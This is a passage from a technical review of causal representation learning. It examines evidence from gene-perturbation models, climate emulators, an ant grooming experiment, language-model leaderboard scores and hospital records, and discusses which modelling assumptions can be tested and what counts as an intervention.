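Results from different papers are hard to compare because each study filters the data differently. The table includes a third model, from *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder* (Bereket and Karaletsos, 2023).

| Study | Experiment | Cells | Perturbations | Genes measured | Latent variables |
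|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | Norman | 105,128 | 212 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Norman | 108,497 | 105 single, 112 pairs | 5,000 | 105, later 7 |
| Bereket and Karaletsos | Norman | 111,255 | 105 single, 131 pairs | 5,000 | 200 |
| Lopez and colleagues | Replogle | 116,641 | 683 | 1,187 | 50 |
| Bereket and Karaletsos | Replogle | 118,461 | 722 | 1,187 | 100 |

The numbers can differ even within a paper. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* lists 131 pairs in the Norman data but tests on 112, and elsewhere puts the number of perturbations at about 284.

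Both studies of the Replogle data kept only perturbations with strong effects, about 7% of the total. Their results therefore provide little evidence about typical perturbations, and the failed chemical screen suggests that weak ones are much harder.

### Tests on held-out cells and perturbations

Lopez and colleagues tested their model, sVAE+, on the Norman data by holding out the 30 perturbations with the strongest effects and training on the rest. They then froze the network and fitted only the average position of each held-out perturbation in the latent space. This tests whether latent variables learned from some perturbations can describe others, but it does not test prediction of an unseen perturbation, because the fitting uses cells that received it.

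The negative log-likelihood on the held-out perturbations, where lower is better, was 775.3 for sVAE+, 776.3 for an ordinary VAE and 777.9 for the iVAE. The differences are small but several times larger than the variation between training runs. The ordinary VAE does not use labels, so it could not adapt to the new perturbations. The iVAE is a fairer comparison because it adapted in the same way as sVAE+. It had fitted new cells from the *training* perturbations slightly better than sVAE+ did, so sparsity seems to have helped specifically with transfer to new perturbations. On the Replogle data, Lopez and colleagues held out one biological pathway at a time, and sVAE+ had the best likelihood for most of the eight pathways.

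Bereket and Karaletsos's model, SAMS-VAE, represents each cell as a background state plus a shift for every perturbation it received. A learned mask sets most coordinates of each shift to zero. For comparison, they trained a version without masks. The table shows their results on the Replogle data. Pathway accuracy is how often a classifier correctly predicted a perturbation's known pathway from its mask. The last column compares the predicted effects on gene expression with the observed ones.

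| Model | Log-likelihood of test cells | Pathway accuracy | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | −1766.1 | – | 0.765 |
| sVAE+ | −1761.4 | 0.78 | 0.605 |
| SAMS-VAE without masks | −1756.6 | – | 0.571 |
| SAMS-VAE, basic training | −1757.7 | 0.68 | 0.302 |
| SAMS-VAE, improved training | −1756.3 | 0.89 | 0.765 |

The last two rows show the same model under the same assumptions, and only the training method for approximating the distribution of the latent variables differs. Yet the gap in pathway accuracy between them is larger than the gap between SAMS-VAE and sVAE+. Masks hardly changed the likelihood. A conditional VAE, which receives the perturbation label but has no sparse latent structure, predicted the effects as well as the best SAMS-VAE.

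The pathway result is the most interesting because it compares the latent variables with knowledge from outside the model, although the comparison is not fully independent. Replogle and colleagues grouped perturbations by how similarly they changed gene expression in this same experiment, then matched the groups to known pathways. A model that gives similar masks to perturbations with similar effects would do well on this test even if its latent variables were mixtures of the true programmes.

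Likelihood has the same limitation as reconstruction error, because a model that mixes up the latent variables can predict exactly the same cells. Held-out data can show that a representation does not transfer, but choosing among models that predict equally well still depends on the sparsity assumption. Even in Lopez and colleagues' simulation, where that assumption was true and the number of latent variables was known, only about half of the links that sVAE+ reported between perturbations and latent variables were correct.

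### Separating the perturbation from the background

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* argues that the main difficulty is partial intervention. Perturbations affect only a small part of the variation between cells, so a model can reproduce gene expression well while making almost no use of the perturbations.

The paper supports this with a test of three *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on gene expression from many experiments. The researchers froze UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer and trained a linear classifier on each model's representation to identify which perturbation a cell had received. They did the same with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which gene expression varies most. The classifier was more accurate with PCA than with any of the foundation models. Some of the information about the perturbation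 in the expression data is therefore harder for a linear classifier to extract from the foundation models' representations than from PCA, though a nonlinear classifier might still find it there.

The paper's own model, PerturbedVAE, has one block of latent variables for the background and another for whatever responds to perturbations. It did about as well as PCA in this test. However, the encoder for the responsive block takes the perturbation label as input, which makes the label easier to recover from the representation.

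PerturbedVAE's theorem allows some latent variables to remain untargeted. The background variables need only be recovered as a block, but for each responsive variable the data must include a condition in which its causes have no effect on it. That amounts to a perfect intervention, which CRISPR activation does not obviously provide.

The theorem also assumes that the background block takes exactly the same value in a perturbed cell and in the control cell paired with it. This could hold for one cell measured before and after a perturbation, but the measurement destroys the cell. Training therefore pairs each perturbed cell with a different cell from the control group. The two cells have different backgrounds, so the encoder could meet the condition only by giving every cell the same background value, which would carry no information. Because the model must also reconstruct gene expression,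 which favours an informative background block, training ends in a compromise between the two goals that the theorem does not cover. The paper calls its assumptions "generally untestable" on real biological data.

### Predicting pairs, and a baseline that only adds

Predicting the effect of two perturbations together is a harder test, because the training data don't include the combination. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on unperturbed cells and single perturbations from the Norman data, then predicted the average expression under 112 pairs of perturbations. The average R² was 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most.

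The first figure sounds better than it is, because most genes barely respond to a perturbation. Suppose genes' average expression levels have variance 1, and a perturbation causes changes that are unrelated to those levels and have variance 0.02. Predicting no change would then also give an R² of 0.98. The correlation between predicted and observed *changes* is more informative and can be much lower. In the PerturbedVAE paper's experiments on the Replogle data, it was 0.19 for PerturbedVAE, 0.16 for SAMS-VAE, 0.14 for sVAE+ and 0.06 for Zhang and colleagues' model, even though all the perturbations had appeared in training.

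Bereket and Karaletsos had reported 0.765 for SAMS-VAE on data from the same experiment. Their figure pools all perturbations and genes, so a model scores higher if it correctly predicts which perturbations have large effects overall. This may explain much of the gap.

A very simple method, the *additive baseline*, can also predict the effects of pairs of perturbations. If one perturbation raises a gene's average expression by 2 and another raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that both together raise it by 3. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep networks on single and double perturbations, and found that none did better than the simple baselines (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*). The PerturbedVAE paper made the same comparison for its own model and for GEARS, a network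 that uses known relations between genes.

| Method | Correlation of average changes | Error for individual cells |
|---|---|---|
| Additive baseline | 0.91 | 0.442 |
| PerturbedVAE | 0.69 | 0.449 |
| GEARS | 0.46 | 0.586 |

The additive baseline is best on both measures. The paper defends PerturbedVAE by citing its R² for individual cells, which is 0.98, while the baseline's is negative. But when R² is computed with the same formula on the same cells, the method with the smaller error must have the higher R², so the two values cannot measure the same thing.

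PerturbedVAE beats other learned models on the Norman pairs. Its error in the main comparison was 0.447, against 0.489 for a nearest-neighbour method and 0.498 to 0.613 for four foundation models. Bereket and Karaletsos found that SAMS-VAE also predicts unseen pairs well, but often no better than the version without sparsity masks, so sparsity was not essential for good predictions.

A causal model and the additive baseline can make the same prediction even if the causal assumptions are right. Suppose expression is normal with the same covariance in every condition, and two perturbations shift its mean by δ₁ and δ₂. If they change different causal mechanisms, the earlier formula for joint effects (the product of the two densities divided by the baseline density) gives a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ₁ + δ₂, as the additive baseline also predicts. Only pairs with strong interactions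 could distinguish the two models. Bereket and Karaletsos describe the Norman pairs as chosen for such interactions, yet addition still accounts for most of the average response.

### Learned graphs of gene programmes

To find the causal graph among their seven programmes, Zhang and colleagues ran the method several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. It includes DUSP9 → MAPK1 and DUSP9 → ETS2, which both agree with findings reported by Norman and colleagues. However, the model had assigned MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same programme, so these are the same arrow in the graph.

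PerturbedVAE found six programmes, and its graph also has an arrow from the one containing DUSP9 to the one containing MAPK1 and ETS2. It is mildly encouraging that two different methods agree, but both used data from the same experiment.

The PerturbedVAE paper supports seven of its arrows with published biology. For example, laboratory studies have found that TGFBR2 activates CDKN1A. But the programme with TGFBR2 contains 35 of the perturbed genes and the one with CDKN1A contains 27, so the arrow between them covers 945 pairs of genes. Among that many pairs, a literature search would probably find a known link in either direction. In a stronger test, experts would judge the learned arrows mixed with reversed or random ones, without knowing which were which. The paper presents its check only as evidence that the arrows are plausible.

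### Climate: one latent variable per grid cell

Climate scientists cannot intervene on El Niño, so methods that need interventions are of little use to them. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the measurement at each point on a map depends on only one latent variable. Each latent variable then corresponds to a region or set of regions, and may influence the others after a delay.

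Single-parent decoding makes every grid cell an anchor feature. Suppose there is no noise and the air pressure at some point is an invertible function of Z₁. In any other model that satisfies the assumption, the same pressure is a function of a single learned variable Ẑⱼ, so Z₁ must be a function of Ẑⱼ alone. A rotated model, in which the pressure depends on two variables, violates the assumption.

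Brouillard and colleagues confirmed on simulated data that their method recovers the variables when the assumption holds, but they had to take the assumption for granted for the real climate. The assumption fails wherever two large-scale patterns both affect the weather at one place. The model may then include a third variable for the overlap, with arrows to it from the other two, even though it is just a mixture of them. The regions on the map may still look sensible, because neighbouring places have similar weather whatever the underlying causes are. Agreement with known long-distance effects of El Niño is better evidence, but it cannot confirm links that climatologists did not already know.

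Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*. Their system, PICABU, learns to imitate computationally demanding climate simulations and uses a statistical filter to keep long runs stable. They trained it on output from two widely used climate models and report that it reproduces their dynamics accurately. They also removed its components one at a time to check whether each contributes.

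An emulator that imitates a climate simulation well is useful, but as with gene expression, good imitation does not show that the latent variables or the causal arrows are right. Scientists can rerun a simulated climate, unlike the real one, with a changed ocean temperature and compare the result with the emulator's prediction.

### Ants: a randomised experiment with a biased measurement

The ant videos from earlier sections come from an experiment in which most of the causal assumptions hold by design. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed 44 groups of three garden ants to study how ants respond when nestmates have microparticles on their bodies. They assigned the treatment at random, so the difference in average grooming between treated and control groups estimates its causal effect without a causal graph or adjustment for confounders.

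Grooming is the only hidden quantity. Biologists labelled it in the videos, which gave Cadei and colleagues a reference value for the effect. They then simulated a study in which people label only some of the videos and a neural network labels the rest. They trained 6,480 of these networks on top of pretrained image models. The accuracy of the estimated effect depended strongly on which videos people labelled and how the researchers built the classifier. A network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how accurately it estimated the effect.

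Rounding a network's predictions to yes or no before averaging them can hide a treatment effect. Suppose a network correctly gives every frame of the control videos a 30% chance of showing grooming, and every frame of the treated videos a 40% chance. The averages differ by 10 percentage points, which is the true effect. If the researchers round first, every prediction becomes a no and the estimated effect is zero.

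Identifiability theorems alone would not solve this problem, because they do not determine the scale of a latent outcome. Here, the biologists' labels determine it. Yao and colleagues point out that without such labels, one could still estimate a quantity that does not depend on the scale, such as the *mutual information* between treatment and outcome. That would show how strongly the two are related, but not whether the ants groomed more or less.

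The behavioural application has the strongest external evidence of the four, because it has both random assignment and human labels for the outcome. It still depends on the labels being correct, or at least on the annotators having made the same kinds of mistakes in treated and control videos. Cadei and colleagues also repeated the analysis on synthetic images, where they knew the true effect, and again found that modelling choices could bias the estimate.

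### Language models: capabilities inferred from leaderboard scores

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analyse the scores of more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They assume that each score is a linear combination of a few latent capabilities.

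Many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of the same *base model*, the network that a developer trains first and others then adapt. A strong base model tends to raise all its descendants' scores, and this common cause can make unrelated capabilities look connected. Jin and colleagues therefore treat each base model as an environment and compare its descendants with one another, which lets them use Jin and Syrgkanis's earlier theory for linear mixtures. They found that three latent variables explain the scores well, and they interpret these variables as a chain from general problem-solving to instruction following and then to mathematical reasoning.

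Researchers can use the scores to check how well a model with three linear factors fits, but other assumptions are harder to check. The theory requires that the causal graph and the relation between capabilities and scores be the same for every base model, and that the noise terms be independent. Developers who adapt a model often try to improve several benchmarks at once, which would make the noise terms dependent. Many leaderboard entries also share training data or are blends of other entries, so 1,500 models provide less evidence than 1,500 independent ones would.

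Even if all the assumptions hold, the theory does not fully separate the three capabilities. In a chain, the surrounded-node ambiguity leaves the last variable mixed with its direct cause, so the variable called mathematical reasoning may mix mathematics and instruction following. If general problem-solving also affects mathematics directly, the instruction-following variable may also contain general problem-solving.

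The study was designed to avoid the cost of retraining models, so its evidence for the direction of the arrows comes from the leaderboard scores and the assumptions. Yao and colleagues regard a latent causal model as true if it agrees with randomised studies. For the leaderboard, such a study could train a random half of many copies of one base model to follow instructions and give the other half a comparable amount of unrelated training. If the chain is right, the first half should also improve at mathematics but not at general problem-solving.

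## Can the assumptions be checked, and does a recovered model predict what actions do?

Nobody can compare a learned graph of gene programmes with the true one, so a biologist who wants to rely on it needs evidence that the method's assumptions hold or that the model correctly predicts what new perturbations do. Data can show that many of these assumptions are false, but rarely that they are true. An experiment can contradict a causal model's predictions only after someone has decided which intervention in the model corresponds to the experimenter's action.

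### Refuting an assumption and confirming it

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between an assumption that data can refute and one that data can confirm. An assumption has a *testable implication* if every model that satisfies it produces data with some observable property, so the assumption is false if the data lack that property. An assumption is *identifiable* if any two models that produce the same data either both satisfy it or both violate it. Data can confirm an assumption only if it is identifiable. Many assumptions have a testable implication but are not identifiable, because a model that violates them can produce data with the same property.

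The paper applies this to hospital records. Researchers train an encoder on such records to capture patients' physiology, but the records also reflect how care was given, since a blood test has a result only if a clinician ordered it. Researchers can't separate the two by measuring, within a single dataset, how much a test's value reveals about the outcome and how much the decision to order it reveals, because nobody knows the values for untested patients, and clinicians order tests when they suspect a problem. In a small example, two models match on everything observed, but the value and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one and 0.556 bits in the other.

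Another way is to compare hospitals, since biology should be the same everywhere while care differs. Suppose that 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B have sepsis, and that at both hospitals 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others die. An encoder reduces each record to a warning flag, which is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. About 79% of flagged patients at A have sepsis, compared with 95% at B, so 67.6% of flagged patients die at A and 77.3% at B, although the biology is the same. A second model, in which the flag is always right and the hospitals' care differs, produces the same data.

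| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis at A and B | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Errors in the flag | 10% | none |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis at A and B | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients at A and B | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from A to B | none | 9.6 points higher risk |

About 340 flagged patients per hospital are usually enough to detect the gap, but no number of patients can show which model is right.

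Equal death rates would not prove that the mechanisms are the same either. A drug used only at B might raise the risk of death by five percentage points for half of the patients and lower it by five for the rest, so the averages would match even though the mechanisms differ. Shahin and colleagues point out that such exact cancellation is unusual, so equal rates would still favour the simpler explanation that the mechanisms are the same.

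The comparison tests three assumptions together: that the outcome depends on physiology in the same way everywhere, that ordering a test does not directly affect the outcome, and that patients with the same encoder output have the same mix of physiological states at every hospital. The paper's table of assumptions lists all three as impossible to check from the records. If the death rates differ, at least one assumption is false, and in the example it is the third.

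Outside information helps. If a validation study found that the flag was wrong for only 5% of patients, differences between the hospitals' patients could explain a gap of at most 7.5 points, so the observed gap of 9.6 would be evidence against equal biology. Giving every patient two imperfect tests would also be enough, if the tests' errors are independent and the same at both hospitals, each patient is either sick or not sick, and the hospitals' case mix differs. We cannot confirm these conditions from the records, but a laboratory can study the errors its own tests make.

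### Which assumptions leave traces

The assumptions behind causal representation learning differ in the same way.

| Assumption | What could refute it | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient variability | too few environments, or changes with too low a rank | labels that differ while the latent distributions barely do |
| One target per intervention, in a linear model | a change of rank above two in the precision matrix | two targets that together produce a rank of two |
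| Non-normal noise over time | normal noise in the fitted transitions | false variables that fit the transitions equally well |
| Invertible mixing | labelled examples of different states that look identical | a hidden object that no label mentions |
| No hidden common cause | related changes in separate mechanisms, under further assumptions | a common cause with a constant influence |
| Correct intervention targets | a worse fit to new data than with other targets | a soft intervention that looks perfect on a false variable |

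Sufficient variability can be partly checked from an experiment's design. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each perturbation shifts the latent variables by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. Its theorem requires shifts in as many independent directions as there are latent variables. Six single-gene perturbations therefore cannot identify seven variables, and even seven might not be enough, since two genes may shift the variables in the same direction. A user can calculate the number of independent directions in the fitted model, but this settles the question only if the theorem's other assumptions hold, including normal latent variables, noise-free invertible mixing and a known number of variables. Moran and Aragam note that the number of variables may be unknown.

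Assuming the wrong intervention targets sometimes makes a model fit the data poorly, as in the two-variable simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues. They found a similar result with three variables and one intervention on each, but there they gave the model the causal order.

Recovery can succeed even when a condition is violated, because most theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. In the experiments of *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020), a network recovered two latent variables from three groups of data, though the theory requires more groups. With five groups but 10,000 observations instead of 100,000, it split one of the variables in two.

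### A test for hidden common causes

Data from many environments can show signs of hidden confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, assume that separate causal mechanisms change independently. For example, how a hospital chooses treatments should be unrelated to how patients respond to them.

Suppose that doctors give sicker patients a higher dose, but nobody records severity. In each hospital,

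dose = usual dose + severity + noise,

outcome = dose + severity + noise,

where severity and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Regressing the outcome on the dose then gives

average outcome = 1.5 · dose − 0.5 · usual dose.

The true effect of the dose is 1, so the slope is biased. An analyst with data from only one hospital cannot detect this bias. Across many hospitals, the intercept of the outcome regression falls as the usual dose rises, so a parameter of one mechanism predicts a parameter of the other. The algorithm fits both regressions in each environment (here, each hospital) and measures how strongly their parameters vary together. It then shuffles the pairing of parameters across environments to estimate how much of this association could be due to chance.

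A rejection means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which. There may be a hidden common cause, or the mechanisms may not be independent, for example because hospitals that prescribe high doses also have better nurses. The regressions may also have the wrong form. In simulations with quadratic relations, linear regressions raised the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

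Confounding remains possible if the test doesn't reject. The test can detect it only if the treatment policy or the distribution of the hidden cause differs between environments, because otherwise there is no variation to correlate. Even then, the differences can cancel. For example, if average severity varies between hospitals as much as the usual dose does, and both are independent and normal, the average dose is their sum and the intercept is half their difference. The sum and difference are independent, as in the rotation that makes ICA fail, so the test can't detect the confounding from these two parameters.

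Karlsson and Krijthe also tried the test on records of twin births in the United States, using states as environments and generating treatments and outcomes from the real covariates. The test detected hidden confounders more often than two competing tests did, and rarely reported any when all five confounders were observed. These results are for treatments and outcomes that are observed directly. If the variables were instead a lamp and a thermometer recovered from photographs, the test could also reject because the encoder had mixed them.

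### Checks that don't need the true variables

A user can hold some interventions out of training and test whether the model predicts their effects. A wrong prediction shows that something is wrong with the model, but a correct one is only weak evidence that it has recovered the individual latent variables. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues prove that their model can predict unseen combinations of perturbations even if it recovers the variables only up to a rotation or reflection. For example, if one perturbation shifts the latent variables by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), both together shift them by (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the separate shifts are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which add up to (1.41, 0). This is the same combined shift in rotated coordinates, so a model with the rotated variables predicts the same cells as one with the original variables. *Identifying Representations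 for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) similarly proves that recovering the variables up to an affine transformation is enough to predict the effects of interventions outside the range seen in training.

How well a model predicts held-out interventions also depends on which ones are held out. Data from perturbing genes 1 and 2 do not determine the effect of perturbing gene 3, even if they identify the whole latent space up to a rotation. Zhang and colleagues' cell model has the same limit. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) explains that the model can predict the effect of a pair of perturbations only if both single perturbations were in the training data. On real gene data, the method of von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues did better than earlier deep-learning models but no better than a linear version of itself.

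An easier check is to train the same method from several random starts. A user can match the coordinates of two runs and calculate an MCC between them without knowing the true variables. If the runs disagree, either the variables are not identifiable or some runs did not reach the best solution. Even a user who did not know the inputs could have noticed a problem from the conflicting graphs that the contrastive method produced in the light tunnel. Agreement is weaker evidence because, for example, a method that wrongly rules out effects within a time step could return the same false temperature variable every time.

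A user can also simulate data with known latent variables, matching the number of observations, the environments and the noise to the real dataset. If the method fails on the simulated data, it is unlikely to work on the real data. Success on simulated data is less informative, since the contrastive method did well on the light tunnel's simulator and still failed on real images. Breaking one assumption at a time, for example by hiding an object in some images, shows which violations harm the method's performance most. *CausalVerse* allows such changes, although its scenes do not imitate any particular dataset.

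### Omar, Sofia and the prediction that cannot fail

Held-out interventions can test a recovered model only if we know which intervention an action carries out. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald introduce this problem with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Omar has measured two jointly normal quantities, A and B, with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. He is sure there is no hidden confounder but does not know which causes which. Sofia is certain that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that the distribution of A will not change.

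On Omar's first attempt, B still varies. On his second, B is always 5, but A is always 1, and Sofia tells him that he intervened on A as well. On his third, B is 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

No result could have proved her wrong, because she predicted that intervening on B alone would leave A's distribution unchanged, and she accepts an action as such an intervention only if it does. A colleague who believes that B causes A could protect that belief in the same way. The colleague's model fits Omar's original data equally well, and it predicts that setting B to 5 gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. The colleague would dismiss the third attempt as an intervention on both variables.

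Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions an *interpretation*. A model has *interventional validity* under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. Under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is valid. The paper proves that anyone who accepts the following four requirements ends up with her rule, at least for actions that change the distribution:

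- If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow counts as no intervention.

For experiments to be able to refute a model, its interpretation must therefore give up at least one of these requirements, and not every choice works. One option drops the first requirement and counts only perfect interventions. Another drops the second and counts any action that gives the target the right new distribution, even if the action also changes other variables. A third counts only the simplest action that achieves the change, so if participants took up smoking and also began to exercise, their behaviour would not count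 as an intervention on smoking alone. This third option needs a measure of simplicity from outside the model.

Total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, illustrates how a stricter rule can refute a model that Sofia's rule would not. Suppose that LDL and HDL vary independently with equal variance, and that a unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 while a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In undisturbed data, the score rises by an average of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol. A diet that adds one unit of LDL raises the total by 1 and the score by 2. If the diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, this result refutes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease with an effect of 0.5. Under Sofia's rule, the diet would count as an intervention on both variables, so the result would not refute the model. An encoder that returned the sum of two latent variables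 could cause the same problem.

### The right variables and a wrong prediction

Even perfect recovery does not guarantee that a model correctly predicts what actions do. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two variables and three actions. The variables can be pictured as a lamp's brightness and the temperature on a thermometer, both with variance 1 throughout.

| Action | Mean brightness | Mean temperature | Correlation |
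|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turn up the dimmer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch on a thermostat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit a brighter bulb that also gives off extra heat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A learner sees linear mixtures of the two variables under the first three conditions. The dimmer and the thermostat are perfect interventions on single variables, so the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies, and the learner recovers both variables and the arrow between them. Changing the bulb then gives brightness the same new distribution as the dimmer did, so it counts as the same intervention under either of the first two non-circular rules. The model predicts a mean temperature of 0.5, but the actual mean is 1.

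The learning worked correctly, but the theorem's assumptions concern the environments in the training data, while interventional validity depends on every action the user might take. The user would have to make a further assumption, for example that each future action affects one variable. Component-wise recovery then preserves validity under the second of the three interpretations.

### Is there one true representation?

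That last result also supports the paper's claim that no causal representation is unique. If a model that uses brightness and temperature makes valid predictions, so does one that uses the cube of brightness and the logarithm of temperature, and Jørgensen and colleagues consider neither pair more real than the other. Quite different models can also be valid. In another of their examples, the available actions change two variables together in a way that lets a model with the arrow reversed predict every result.

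von Kügelgen and colleagues had argued that exact outcomes are unpredictable because the scale of the variables is arbitrary. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that a user can work in the learned scale. An action sets the first learned coordinate to 3 if the encoder returns 3 after the action, and the model's predictions for the other coordinates are then open to testing. Some quantities do not depend on the scale at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for a measure of how strongly one variable influences another, so the strengths of the arrows in a recovered graph carry meaning.

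Most of the field nevertheless aims to recover a ground truth, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* describes. This gives researchers a definite target, which they need to calculate an MCC or T-MEX. Interventional validity alone is too weak a target, since an encoder that returns zero for every image satisfies the definition. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further criteria, such as keeping most of the information and having a real action for every modelled intervention, but leave open how to choose among these criteria.

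The ground-truth view is most convincing in engineered systems. A computer sets the light tunnel's five inputs, and setting the red level to 200 has a clear meaning. But even known variables can be ambiguous. In the spring scene of *CausalVerse*, a user can't change the cylinder's mass alone, so making it heavier means choosing between changing its height and changing its radius.

To act on a learned model, someone who takes the ground-truth view has to argue that the training data met the theorem's assumptions, find out which real quantity each coordinate represents, and work out its units. On the other view, the user lists the possible actions, states in advance which intervention each one counts as, and tests the model's predictions on some of them. Established sciences often have conventions for matching actions to interventions, but newer subjects may not. Jørgensen and colleagues note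 that there is no shared intuition about whether two training procedures meant to make a language model more honest are the same intervention.

Before a gene experiment, a laboratory could specify that a particular CRISPR guide counts as an intervention on one gene programme, and decide how to treat cells in which the guide has only a partial effect. If the cells then respond differently from the prediction, nobody can defend the model just by claiming afterwards that the guide had a second target. The mismatch does not show whether the model or the specification was wrong, but measuring the guide's off-target effects separately could help to decide.
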